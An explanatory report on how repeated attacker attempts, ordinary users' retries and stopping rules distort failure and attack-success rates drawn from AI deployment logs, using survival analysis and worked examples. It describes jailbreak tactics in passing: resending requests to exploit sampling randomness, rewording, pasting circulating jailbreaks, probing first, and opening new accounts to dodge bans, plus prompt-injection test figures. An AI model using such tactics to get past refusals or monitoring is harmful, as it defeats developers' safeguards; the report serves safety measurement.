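# How repeated attacker attempts distort failure statistics drawn from deployment logs

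## What a deployment log records and what its failure rates measure

A deployment log is a developer's record of the requests people send to an AI model in everyday use and the model's replies. Developers use these logs to estimate how often a model fails, where a failure is any output the developer did not want, such as instructions for a crime. The usual estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of requests. But some users are trying to get a failure, and a user who is refused can keep asking until the model complies or the user gets bored or is banned. The log includes all of these retries. The failure rate therefore depends on users' patience as well as the model's behaviour, and the same model can have different failure rates in two different months because different people used it.

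Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of rewording or disguising such a request so that the model complies anyway, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters. Jailbreaks turn up in ordinary traffic. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT on a public website, and found that users pasted in exact copies of jailbreaks that circulated online. One of these, nicknamed "Narotica", occurred 3,903 times but came from only 211 apparent users, an average of more than 18 times each.

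Red-teaming is the same kind of probing, done by testers who want to find a system's weaknesses. The main statistical difference is who sets the number of tries. A tester can decide on 200 tries per request and make all 200. In a log, each user decides when to stop, and the condition that makes them stop is called the stopping rule. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume a simple rule in which the attacker keeps going until one try works or the budget runs out.

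In this report, a goal is the particular output a user wants, and an attempt is one request made to get it, together with the model's reply. A user may make many attempts at one goal. An attacker's success is the same event as the model's failure.

### What an entry holds

A typical entry might read: account 4417, conversation 92, 14:03:22, the text of the request, the text of the reply, and the label "refused". OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a standard list of fields for software that records its interactions with AI models, has fields for the conversation's identifier, the messages in both directions, the settings that control randomness and an evaluator's label. It has no field for the account, so a company that wants one has to add it. The WildChat website had no accounts and recorded IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. WildChat's largest public release gives the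 time of each reply to the second, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), but it leaves out the conversations flagged as toxic, which an analyst of failures would most want to see.

The way logs store conversations can also inflate counts. In OpenTelemetry's list, the field for the model's input holds the whole chat history, because the model processes that history again at every turn. A five-turn conversation therefore leaves five entries, each repeating the earlier turns, and a search that ignores this repetition would find a harmful request from the first turn five times. Zhao and colleagues had to join 2.7 million stored turns into just over a million conversations before counting anything.

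The label comes from a grader, which research papers often call the judge. It may be a person, a rule (such as checking whether the reply contains a stock refusal phrase) or another model. Graders disagree a good deal. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic tools over the chatbot's replies, and one flagged 3.91% as toxic while the other flagged 5.18%. Both tools flagged 2.50% of the replies, and at least one flagged 6.58%, so the failure rate calculated from the same log depends on how the analyst combines the tools.

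When failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can outnumber them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) draws a comparison with medicine, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if a disease affects one person in 10,000. If failures are that rare and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real failure. Every retry adds another reply that the grader may misjudge.

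Logs usually lack some of the information an analyst needs. Entries don't identify the user's goal, so someone has to judge whether five similar requests are five attempts at one output or attempts at several. Logs don't normally connect two accounts that belong to one person either. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of the WildChat data, excludes 3,099 scrambled IP addresses, which account for 677,000 conversations, as probable shared networks. It then treats each remaining address as a user and urges caution about the results. Logs also don't usually show why a user stopped trying. The "finish reasons" field in OpenTelemetry's list records only why the model stopped generating text.

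### Why a request can fail on one try and not on the next

A language model writes its reply one fragment at a time, normally picking each fragment at random from a weighted set of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely candidates. The model can therefore refuse a request and then comply when the same request is sent again.

To measure how often the verdict on the same request changes, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draw). Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely fragment, the verdict changed for 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this partly to small differences in the hardware's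 arithmetic and partly to inconsistent grading. His verdicts had three grades (refusal, partial compliance, full compliance), so a change was not always between refusal and full compliance. Larger commercial models may behave differently.

A user can exploit this randomness without any skill by resending the same request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old open model from Meta. Their model-based grader counted no successes with one reply per request, but at least one success on half the requests with 100 replies each. The share was closer to 42% in an informal check by hand.

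Rewording works differently, because each new wording has its own chance of success. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which at least one of the attacker's wordings works. If one wording works on 30 requests out of 100 and another works on 30 different ones, each has a success rate of 30%, but a user who tries both succeeds on 60% of the requests.

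Many chat interfaces have a "regenerate" button that replaces the last reply with a new one. The model receives exactly the same conversation as before, so regenerating draws again from the same distribution of replies. If the user instead retypes the request after a refusal, the model also reads that refusal, unless the user opens a new conversation. OpenTelemetry has no field for the button, and a regeneration may look like any other request with an identical history. A single request can also ask for several replies, and its one log entry then covers several attempts.

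### Four rates that share a name

The invented log below has three users and four goals. A real log would not include the goals or the last column, which are here to help the reader.

| User | Goal | Replies, in order | Why the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | failure | she had what she wanted |
| Ben | 2 | refusal, refusal, refusal, failure | he had what he wanted |
| Ben | 3 | five refusals | the developer banned him |
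| Cora | 4 | five refusals | she lost interest |

There are 15 attempts and two failures. Four quantities, each of which somebody might reasonably call "the failure rate", come out as follows.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | failures ÷ attempts | 2/15 = 13% | How many bad outputs will reviewers have to handle? |
| Per first attempt | goals that failed on the first attempt ÷ goals | 1/4 = 25% | What is the risk for someone who asks once? |
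| Per goal within five attempts | goals with a failure in the first five attempts ÷ goals | 2/4 = 50% | How far does a determined attacker get? |
| Per user | users with at least one failure ÷ users | 2/3 = 67% | How many people came away with something they should not have? |

The per-attempt rate is the right one for planning reviewers' workload. If a similar group of people makes 15,000 attempts next month, reviewers should expect about 2,000 failures. But the rate is a poor guide to the model, because it also depends on how often people retry. If Cora had given up after one refusal instead of five, the rate would have been 2/11, or 18%, with the same model.

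An ordinary user asks once and takes the answer, so the failure rate on first attempts comes closest to measuring that user's risk. The estimate should include only first attempts by ordinary users. Ana, Ben and Cora are all trying to cause a failure, and a jailbreak copied from the internet is unlike anything an ordinary user would type, even when it is a first attempt.

The per-user rate counts people, which suits a developer who must decide how many accounts to investigate. It rises as each person pursues more goals or makes more attempts, so a few busy weeks can increase it.

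The success rate per goal within N attempts is usually called ASR@N, where ASR stands for attack success rate. If every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. An ASR without its N is therefore close to meaningless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the grader, while the other had drawn only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

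The choice of N, the number of attempts to assume per target, depends on a judgement about the attacker. Feng and colleagues argue for large values because attackers can automate thousands of attempts. In its September 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic calls many attempts per target a deliberately permissive assumption, partly because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Both points are right, but for different attackers. Someone running a script against an open model on their own computer can't be banned, while a person with one account on a monitored service may be banned before attempt 50.

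That report also includes real tests in which two of the rates differ widely. The tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else, but the rates are counted the same way. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer. It succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts, or 0.07%. Those successes were in different scenarios, so the rate per scenario was 2 in 14, or 14%, which is 200 times higher.

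The choice of rate can change which model looks safer. In the same tests, without the extra safeguards, 3.57% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning off, and 2.50% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Counted by scenario, Opus 5 failed in 4 of 14 and Fable 5 in 6 of 14, though a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance.

A failure rate's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, but in the jailbreak literature it is a share of goals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from an industry consortium, defines the term as the share of responses that break the rules. The invented log has an attack success rate of 13% under the MLCommons definition and 50% as a share of goals with five attempts allowed.

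The same confusion affects figures from production logs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers describe the users' state and don't measure model failures. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the figures, changed this to 0.15% of weekly conversations and multiplied it by 800 million users to get 1.2 million conversations. The calculation actually gives 1.2 million people, each of whom may have had any number of conversations.

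An analyst who has a record of every attempt, with its user and goal, can compute whichever rate a decision calls for, but usually can't do so from a published percentage alone. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because earlier studies had not logged enough detail to redo the calculations.

### Runs that end before a failure

Cora stopped after five refusals. An analyst can tell from her entries that the first failure, if there was ever going to be one, would have come on attempt six or later. Statisticians call this censoring. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things take to happen. The standard example is a patient who leaves a medical trial alive, because the doctors know only that she lived at least that long.

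The censoring does not affect ASR@5, because Cora made all five attempts, but it does affect ASR@10. The model has already failed on goals 1 and 2, so both count as failures for any larger N. Goals 3 and 4 are unresolved, so the true figure could be 50%, 75% or 100%. Without any evidence about attempts six to ten, an analyst who assumes the model would have kept resisting in the two unfinished runs gets 50%, and one who excludes those runs as incomplete gets 100%.

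Ben's run at goal 3, like Cora's, ends after five refusals, but a sixth attempt might have been more likely to succeed for Ben than for Cora. Cora may have left because nothing in the replies suggested that the model would comply. Ben may have been getting close, and the developer's monitoring may have caught him for that reason.

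## How stopping at the first failure changes the counts

Ana stopped once she had what she wanted, and Ben did the same at goal 2. An attacker who needs an output only once will naturally stop at the first failure. Under this rule, every run in which the attacker succeeds contains exactly one failure, which is the last attempt. Whether this distorts a failure rate depends on how the analyst averages and on whether some goals are harder than others.

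### When every goal is equally hard

Suppose every goal has the same chance p of a failure on each attempt, attempts are independent, and every user keeps trying until the first failure, then stops. The average run then lasts 1/p attempts. With p = 10%, a thousand users make about 10,000 attempts and get 1,000 failures, so the measured per-attempt rate is about 10%, and stopping at the first failure hasn't distorted it.

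The ratio of expected failures to expected attempts is also p if users give up after K attempts. The expected number of failures per run is then 1 − (1 − p)^K, and the expected number of attempts is that quantity divided by p. Similarly, a gambler who leaves the roulette table after her first win changes how many spins she plays, but not her odds on each spin.

The trouble starts when an analyst, worried that heavy users will dominate the figures, works out each user's own failure share first and then averages the shares. A user who succeeds on the first attempt has a share of 100%, one who succeeds on the second has 50%, and one who succeeds on the tenth has 10%. A run ends on attempt k with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), so the average share is

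p × [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = −p ln p / (1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 10% this comes to 25.6%, more than two and a half times the true figure. For p = 1% it is 4.7%, nearly five times too high. Lucky users cause the error. One user in ten succeeds at once when p is 10%, and those users alone contribute 10 of the 25.6 percentage points, although their goals were no easier than anyone else's.

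Benchmark code can introduce this error unnoticed. Researchers usually measure success within k attempts with a formula that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies it to both jailbreaks and ordinary problems. The experimenter draws n replies to each request, with n much larger than k, counts the c successes among them, and computes 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The result is the chance that k replies picked at random from the n include at least one success.

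The formula works because the experimenter fixed n beforehand and kept drawing after a success. In a log of runs that stop at the first failure, c is 1 and n is the number of attempts the user made. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the user's own failure rate, and averaging it over users again gives 25.6%, when the true rate is 10%. For k = 5 it gives 67% (counting runs shorter than five attempts as successes), when the true figure is 41%. If no users quit early, the analyst could get the right answer for k = 5 by counting the goals that failed within five attempts.

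### Counting until a set number of failures

The per-attempt rate has a small bias of its own, which matters when failures are few. Placed end to end, the runs of r successful users form one sequence that stops at the r-th failure, after n attempts in all. This is called inverse sampling, in which the number of failures is fixed and the number of attempts varies.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed counting cells until a set number of the wanted type had turned up, to save work at the microscope. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) describes the problems with counting a fixed total of 1,000 blood cells. If a type makes up 20% of them, the estimate is accurate to within about 1.3 points, which is more precise than many purposes require. If it makes up 1%, the error is about 0.31 points, and the result can't be distinguished from 2%. Haldane's method avoids both problems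 because the relative error depends mostly on the number of wanted cells counted.

The obvious estimate from such a count, r/n, is slightly too high on average. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945), Haldane proved that (r − 1)/(n − 1) is right on average. The last attempt must be a failure, because the counting stopped there. Removing it leaves n − 1 attempts containing r − 1 failures, with every order equally likely. Given these totals, the chance that the first attempt was a failure is therefore (r − 1)/(n − 1). Averaged over all possible sequences, this must equal the overall chance that a first attempt fails, which is p.

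With 10 failures in 100 attempts, Haldane's estimate is 9/99, or 9.1%, compared with 10% from dividing failures by attempts. With 1,000 failures in 10,000 attempts, the two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In small logs, random error is a bigger problem than this difference. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) recommends the method for estimating how common a rare fish is. It gives the typical error for a rare event as just under 50% of the estimate after 6 catches, 24% after 20 and 10% after 100. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, proved that after ten events no estimator is guaranteed, with 95% confidence for every possible p, to be within a factor smaller than about 1.88 of the true value.

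Haldane's formula doesn't work for a single user, where r = 1. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Unbiased estimator* shows that the only estimate that is right on average in this case is 1 if the failure came on the first attempt and 0 if it came later. The encyclopedia presents this as an example of an unbiased estimator that can be useless, and it is useless for one user because it gives 0 whether the failure came on attempt 2 or attempt 2,000. Averaged over many users, though, it becomes the share of first attempts that failed, which is the per-user average that the analyst with the 25.6% should have used.

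The formula assumes that every run ends at its first failure and that the user and the developer's grader agree on what counts as a failure. Real logs often violate both assumptions. Some users quit before any failure occurs. Users also decide when to stop by their own judgment, while the grader labels the replies. A user may leave satisfied with a reply that the grader marked as a refusal, or keep going after a partial answer that the grader counted as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that when an automated attack stops based on an evaluator's verdict, a different evaluator would have left a different set of replies to study.

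### When some goals are harder than others

The analysis above assumes that p is the same for every goal. Real goals differ in difficulty, which makes even the per-attempt rate an unreliable measure of the model.

Suppose 2,000 users each have one goal. Half have an easy goal, with a 50% chance of failure on each attempt, and half have a hard one, with a 1% chance. Each user stops at the first failure or after 20 attempts. The expected log, rounded to whole numbers, looks like this.

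| | Easy goals | Hard goals | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts | 2,000 | 18,209 | 20,209 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 182 | 1,182 |
| Failures on the first attempt | 500 | 10 | 510 |
| Average of users' own shares | 69.3% | 3.4% | 36.4% |

The same model produces four different rates, all counted correctly. The per-attempt rate is 5.8% (1,182 of 20,209). The first-attempt rate is 25.5% (510 of 2,000), which is also the plain average of 50% and 1%. Averaging each user's success rate gives 36.4%, and 59.1% of users eventually succeed.

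Users with easy goals stop after two attempts on average. Users with hard goals mostly keep trying until they give up, so hard goals account for 90% of the attempts even though they are half of the goals. The per-attempt rate is therefore a weighted average of the two chances, with nine times as much weight on the chance for hard goals.

The mix of failures shifts too. Hard goals produce 2% of the failures on first attempts and 15% of all failures in the log. A safety team that reads every logged failure will therefore see far more failures on hard goals than if it read only first attempts, which could be useful if hard goals are more dangerous. But the team shouldn't conclude that 15% of the model's weaknesses involve hard goals.

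### Changing patience with the model unchanged

Now keep the same model and the same goals and vary only how soon users give up.

| Users give up after | Attempts per user | Per-attempt rate | Users who ever succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 1.0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 5 attempts | 3.4 | 14.9% | 50.9% |
| 20 attempts | 10.1 | 5.8% | 59.1% |
| 100 attempts | 32.7 | 2.5% | 81.7% |
| never | 51.0 | 2.0% | 100% |

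The per-attempt rate falls by a factor of 13 from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of users who get what they want rises from a quarter to 100%. Someone watching only the per-attempt rate would think the model was becoming safer.

In the bottom row, nobody gives up, so each goal yields one failure and takes 1/p attempts on average. The rate is therefore the number of goals divided by the sum of the 1/p values. This is the harmonic mean of the chances, here 2/(2 + 100) = 2.0%. A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest values, so a modest number of very hard goals can pull the rate almost to zero. Haldane's correction doesn't help, because it removes only small-sample bias, and with mixed goals the pooled rate still converges to the harmonic mean.

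The same arithmetic can make a useful safeguard look harmful. If a developer starts banning attackers after 5 attempts instead of 20, the per-attempt rate rises from 5.8% to 14.9%, although fewer users succeed. It can also make a worse model look better. Suppose a new model fails 60% of the time on easy goals and 2% on hard ones, both worse than the old model. Its per-attempt rate is 7.3% when users make up to 20 attempts, compared with 14.9% for the old model when users stop after 5.

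Comparisons of two models or two months therefore need some evidence that people were equally persistent in both. The number of attempts per goal can provide some, but it also depends on the model, because runs end sooner when a model fails more readily.

### Why a random message tends to come from a persistent user

A developer that can't grade every reply may grade a random sample of messages, but this reproduces the distortion. Someone who sent 20 messages is 20 times as likely to enter the sample as someone who sent one. In the two-group log, the average run is 10.1 attempts, while the run containing a randomly drawn message averages 17.7, and nine times out of ten that message concerns a hard goal.

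Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. It works for questions about messages, such as reviewers' workload, but misleads when the analyst treats the sampled messages as representative of users or goals.

Researchers have measured how large this effect can be in IVF, where doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. A woman whose transfer doesn't lead to a birth may try again, while women who succeed early drop out of the figures, much like users with easy goals. In *Conventional outcome reporting per IVF cycle/embryo transfer may systematically underestimate chances*, Griesinger and Larsson (2023) studied 252 women who had a total of 407 frozen embryo transfers. A hundred of the transfers (25%) led to a live birth. When Griesinger and Larsson fitted a model that gave each woman her own chance of success, the average chance per transfer was 36%.

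They also expect the pooled figure to depend on who pays, because patients who pay for themselves make fewer attempts, so fewer late and unpromising attempts enter the denominator. They therefore think international comparisons of pooled rates make little sense without knowing how many attempts each woman had. Free accounts and cheap automation might let attackers make more attempts, as insurance does for patients.

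The 36% depends on an assumption about how chances are spread across women. Clinics also tend to transfer the best embryos first, so some of the decline over successive transfers may come from each woman's own chances falling rather than from which women remain. The mechanism isn't in doubt, and the gap between 25% and 36% suggests it can matter in practice. The gap could be much wider in a deployment log, where goals may range from trivial to almost impossible.

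### Why giving each user equal weight does not repair the rate

The usual remedy for heavy contributors is to count each person only once. *Low-dose clomiphene citrate does not reduce implantation and live birth rates* reports an IVF study in which 499 couples each contributed between 1 and 18 treatment cycles. It repeats the analysis with only one cycle per woman, to avoid oversampling couples who had many cycles and perhaps lower chances of success.

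*Within-cluster resampling* (Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg, 2001) turned the idea into a general method. A cluster is a group of related observations, here one user's attempts at a goal. The analyst picks one observation at random from each cluster, computes the result from those, repeats this many times and averages the results. For a simple rate, the draws are unnecessary because the average approaches the mean of the users' individual rates. Weighting each attempt by one over the number of attempts in its cluster gives the same number.

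The method addresses what statisticians call informative cluster size, where the number of observations in a cluster is related to their outcomes. *An Association Test for Ordinal Outcomes in Clustered Data* gives the example of cancer patients, whose number of clinic visits can indicate how severe their disease is. A plain average over visits would then overrepresent the sickest patients.

Deployment logs seem to have this problem, and equal weighting does correct it for users whose number of attempts doesn't depend on the replies. Suppose people with easy goals always made 2 attempts and people with hard goals always made 18. The per-attempt rate would be 5.9%, and equal weighting would restore the correct average of 25.5%.

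But when users stop at a failure, the length of a run depends on the replies. Equal weighting then gives 36.4% in the two-group log, which is too high by almost as large a proportion as the IVF figure was too low. When every goal had a 10% chance of failure on each attempt, the per-attempt rate was correct, but equal weighting raised the estimate to 25.6%.

*Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives a condition that explains the difference. It treats each observed cluster as part of a larger complete one. Equal weighting recovers the average over the complete clusters if, for a given number of observed members, every set of that size was equally likely to be observed. Teeth that a dentist's records happen to omit might satisfy this condition, but attempts in a run that stops at a failure do not.

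Suppose a user would get failures on attempts 7 and 13 if he made 20 attempts, a failure rate of 10%. If he stops at the first failure, the log shows one failure in seven attempts, or 14%. Seven attempts picked at random from the 20 would average 10%, but the log contains these seven because he stopped when he got a failure. It would contain only his first six attempts, which had no failures, if something else had made him stop there.

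Weighting users equally still gives a meaningful figure for the log, but that figure is not the chance that the model fails when somebody tries to make it fail. Pavlou, Seaman and Copas (2013), in *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference*, explain that an unweighted analysis describes the population of all members, while the weighted analysis describes typical members of typical clusters. In the two-group log, if a reviewer picks a user at random and then one of that user's messages at random, the chance of finding a failure is 36.4%.

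Drawing more observations from each user doesn't correct the inflated failure rate. *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size* (Lee, Kim and Skinner, 2019) extends the method by drawing a fixed number of observations from every cluster, which removes the information in the cluster's size. For a simple rate, however, a random draw from a stopped run contains failures in the same inflated proportion as the run itself.

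### Users who retry until the answer is good

Most people who press "regenerate" are ordinary users rather than attackers. They asked for working code or a straight answer to a medical question, the model got it wrong or refused for no good reason, and they retry until they get an acceptable reply. Because their runs continue after a failure instead of ending there, the distortion changes direction.

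Suppose half of these users have a request on which the model fails 10% of the time, and half have one on which it fails 90% of the time. Everybody retries until the answer is good. Users in the first group need 1.11 attempts on average, of which 0.11 are failures. Users in the second need 10, of which 9 are failures. For every two users, one from each group, the log contains an average of 9.11 failures in 11.11 attempts. That is a failure rate of 82%, although the average chance of failure across users is 50%.

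Difficult requests again make up most of the log, but here they are the ones on which the model fails most. Weighting each run equally gives a failure rate of 40%, which is too low rather than too high as before, because every run now ends in a good answer. First attempts give 50%.

Production logs contain retries by attackers, which pull the per-attempt failure rate down, and retries by dissatisfied users, which push it up. An analyst can't count on these effects cancelling out, because they usually involve different failures. A log may therefore understate how readily the model gives dangerous help and overstate how often it refuses harmless requests. A developer who loosens the model's refusals to correct this apparent imbalance would be responding partly to a distortion caused by retries.

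### When first attempts are enough

This distortion doesn't affect first attempts, because they happen before any stopping rule applies. Each goal contributes exactly one first attempt, however patient the person pursuing it is. First attempts gave the right average in both two-group examples, and Griesinger and Larsson recommend that fertility registries publish at least first-cycle success rates.

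Counting only first attempts makes the estimates less precise. In the log of 2,000 users, the analyst discards 18,209 of the 20,209 attempts. Precision suffers most for hard goals, where first attempts include only 10 failures and the full record includes 182. If the analyst could tell which goals were hard, pooling all the attempts at them would estimate the 1% chance with a relative error of about 7%, compared with 32% from first attempts alone. Pooling is safe within that group because everyone in it has the same p.

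Counting only first attempts is sound when a person's first message is a real attempt at the goal, the log identifies it correctly, and the question is about someone who asks only once. These conditions may not hold for attackers.

An attacker may begin by sending the forbidden request undisguised, to see how the model refuses, or by sending something harmless to set up the conversation. The attempt he expects to work comes third or fourth. If every attacker did this and the model handled all these probes correctly, the first-attempt failure rate would be zero however well the later jailbreaks worked. Starting the count at the first serious attempt would solve the problem, provided the analyst can recognise that attempt without looking at whether it succeeded.

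Other attackers practise elsewhere, for example by spending a week refining a jailbreak against an open model or on another account. Their first attempt in the log is the last of a long search, so it will succeed far more often than an improvised one.

Users with several accounts also distort the first-attempt rate. Suppose the users in the two-group example open a new account after every 5 attempts and the developer doesn't connect the accounts. Someone with a hard goal then supplies up to four "first" attempts, and the apparent first-attempt rate drops from 25.5% to 11.7%. The rate again depends on how long people keep trying. A log that begins on the first of the month causes a smaller error of the same kind, because some users had already started trying before that date and their first logged attempt isn't their first.

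Even if every first attempt is identified correctly, the first-attempt rate depends on the mix of easy and hard goals. If only 30% of goals were easy one month instead of half, the rate would fall to 15.7% with no change in the model. Counting only first attempts removes the effect of attackers' persistence, but a developer comparing two months would still have to compare goals of similar difficulty.

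First attempts also can't show how much an attacker gains by persisting. A first-attempt success rate of 25.5% could come from the two-group mixture, where 59.1% of users succeed within 20 attempts. It could also come from goals that all have a 25.5% chance on each attempt, and then 99.7% would succeed within 20. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs the later attempts and a way to include runs like Cora's, which ended before any failure. The Kaplan-Meier method was designed for such unfinished runs.

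## Estimating attempts to first failure when users quit or are banned

Survival analysis usually measures time in days or months, but for a deployment log it can count attempts instead. A goal survives until the model first fails on it. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a goal survives t attempts. The attack success rate is one minus this probability, so ASR@5 is 1 − S(5).

The hazard, h(t), is the probability of a failure on attempt t, given none before it. A goal that survives five attempts must survive the first, then the second, and so on, so

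S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The product helps because an analyst can estimate each hazard from a different set of users. Cora quit after five refusals, so her run counts towards the first five hazards but not the later ones. Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) builds an estimator on this idea for patients who lose touch with their doctors and vacuum tubes that are broken before they burn out. For each attempt, the analyst divides the number of failures by the number of users who made that attempt and subtracts the result from one. The analyst then multiplies the results for all the attempts together.

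### Ten users, worked by hand

Suppose ten users each have one goal. Three succeed on attempt 1, one on attempt 2 and one on attempt 5. Two quit after attempt 1 and two after attempt 3. The last user makes ten attempts without success.

| Attempt | Users trying | Failures | Hazard | Survival | Quit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0 |
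| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

Survival after attempt 5 is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28, so the estimated ASR@5 is 72%. A raw count gives 50%, because only five of the ten users succeeded. The raw count treats the four early quitters as if the model would have refused them on every remaining attempt. Leaving them out gives five successes among six users, or 83%, which is too high because it removes only unsuccessful runs. In Kaplan and Meier's example, leaving out the early losses lowers survival from about 13% to 1.8%.

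The 72% can also be calculated with weights. Each user starts with a weight of 0.1, and when users quit, those still trying split the quitters' weight equally. The two who quit after attempt 1 leave 0.2 to five users, raising each to 0.14. The two who quit after attempt 3 leave 0.28 to two users, raising each to 0.28. The successes on attempts 1, 2 and 5 have weights of 0.3, 0.14 and 0.28, which add up to 0.72. The one person who succeeded on attempt 5 counts as almost three users.

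An estimate that depends so heavily on one person is imprecise. The usual formula for its variance is S(t)² times the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the attempts with failures, where n is the number of users trying and d the number of failures. Here it gives a standard error of 22 percentage points. Kaplan and Meier suggest converting this into an effective sample size, which is 4.3 for the ten users, so the log is about as informative as one from four users who all persisted for five attempts. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. If one person with a good jailbreak pursues six goals, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

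The average number of attempts to first failure is harder to estimate than the curve. The five successful runs averaged two attempts, but that average leaves out the users who stopped before succeeding. The full average is unknown because nobody knows when the user who stopped at attempt 10 would have succeeded. Kaplan and Meier repeat Irwin's earlier suggestion to average only up to a chosen limit. With a limit of ten, each user counts as having made ten attempts or the number needed for a failure, whichever is smaller. The average is then the sum of the survival values from S(0), which is 1, to S(9). For the ten users it is 4.8 attempts. Beyond attempt 10 the curve is undefined, and S(20) could be anything from 0 to 0.28.

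The Kaplan-Meier method removes the effect of user patience that made the per-attempt rate misleading. In the two-group example (easy goals with a 50% chance of success per attempt, hard ones with 1%), the per-attempt rate fell from 14.9% to 5.8% when users made up to 20 attempts instead of 5. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of ASR@5 is 50.9% in both cases, because attempts after the fifth extend the curve without changing its first five steps.

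This works because everyone in that example gives up at the same point, whatever their goal. More generally, the method assumes that users who quit would have had the same chance of a failure on later attempts as users who stayed. An experimenter can ensure this by fixing the limit in advance. Topol (2026) set it at ten tries per prompt in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*. The assumption isn't guaranteed to hold in a log, because users set their own limits.

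### Comparing two models or two months

Suppose the next month's log also has ten users. One succeeds on attempt 1, one on attempt 2, and the other eight each make ten attempts without success. The estimated ASR@5 is 20%, down from 72%. The log-rank test checks whether chance could explain this gap. If the months do not differ, each month's share of the successes on a given attempt should match its share of the users making that attempt.

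| Attempt | Trying, month 1 | Trying, month 2 | Failures, both months | Expected in month 1 | Observed in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 | 2.91 | 5 |

Month 1 had 2.09 more failures than expected. The standard deviation of that difference, if the months were alike, is 1.19, so the result is 1.75 standard deviations from zero. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. With ten users a month, even a fall from 72% to 20% is weak evidence that anything changed. (The 8% is itself approximate in a sample this small.)

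The test allows people to quit more often in one month than in the other, provided that quitting has nothing to do with difficulty within either month. It gives no estimate of how much safer the second month was. For that, analysts usually turn to the model in Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*. In the model, a characteristic z, such as the month or the version of the AI model, multiplies the hazard by a constant factor:

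h(t | z) = h₀(t) × exp(βz).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape. The proportional-hazards assumption is that the factor exp(β) is the same on attempt 1 as on attempt 50. Because attempts are whole numbers, many users have their first failure at the same attempt number. For such data, Cox gives a version in which the factor multiplies the odds, h/(1 − h). A factor of 2 then raises a 10% chance to 18% and a 50% chance to 67%.

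The analyst can estimate the factor without knowing the baseline hazard. In the table, two users from month 1 and eight from month 2 make a fifth attempt, and one of the ten gets a failure. The chance that this user comes from month 1 is 2/10 if the factor for month 1 is 1, and (2 × 4)/(2 × 4 + 8), or one half, if the factor is 4. The baseline cancels out because it applies equally to everyone on the same attempt. The estimate is the factor that makes the observed failures, taken together, most probable.

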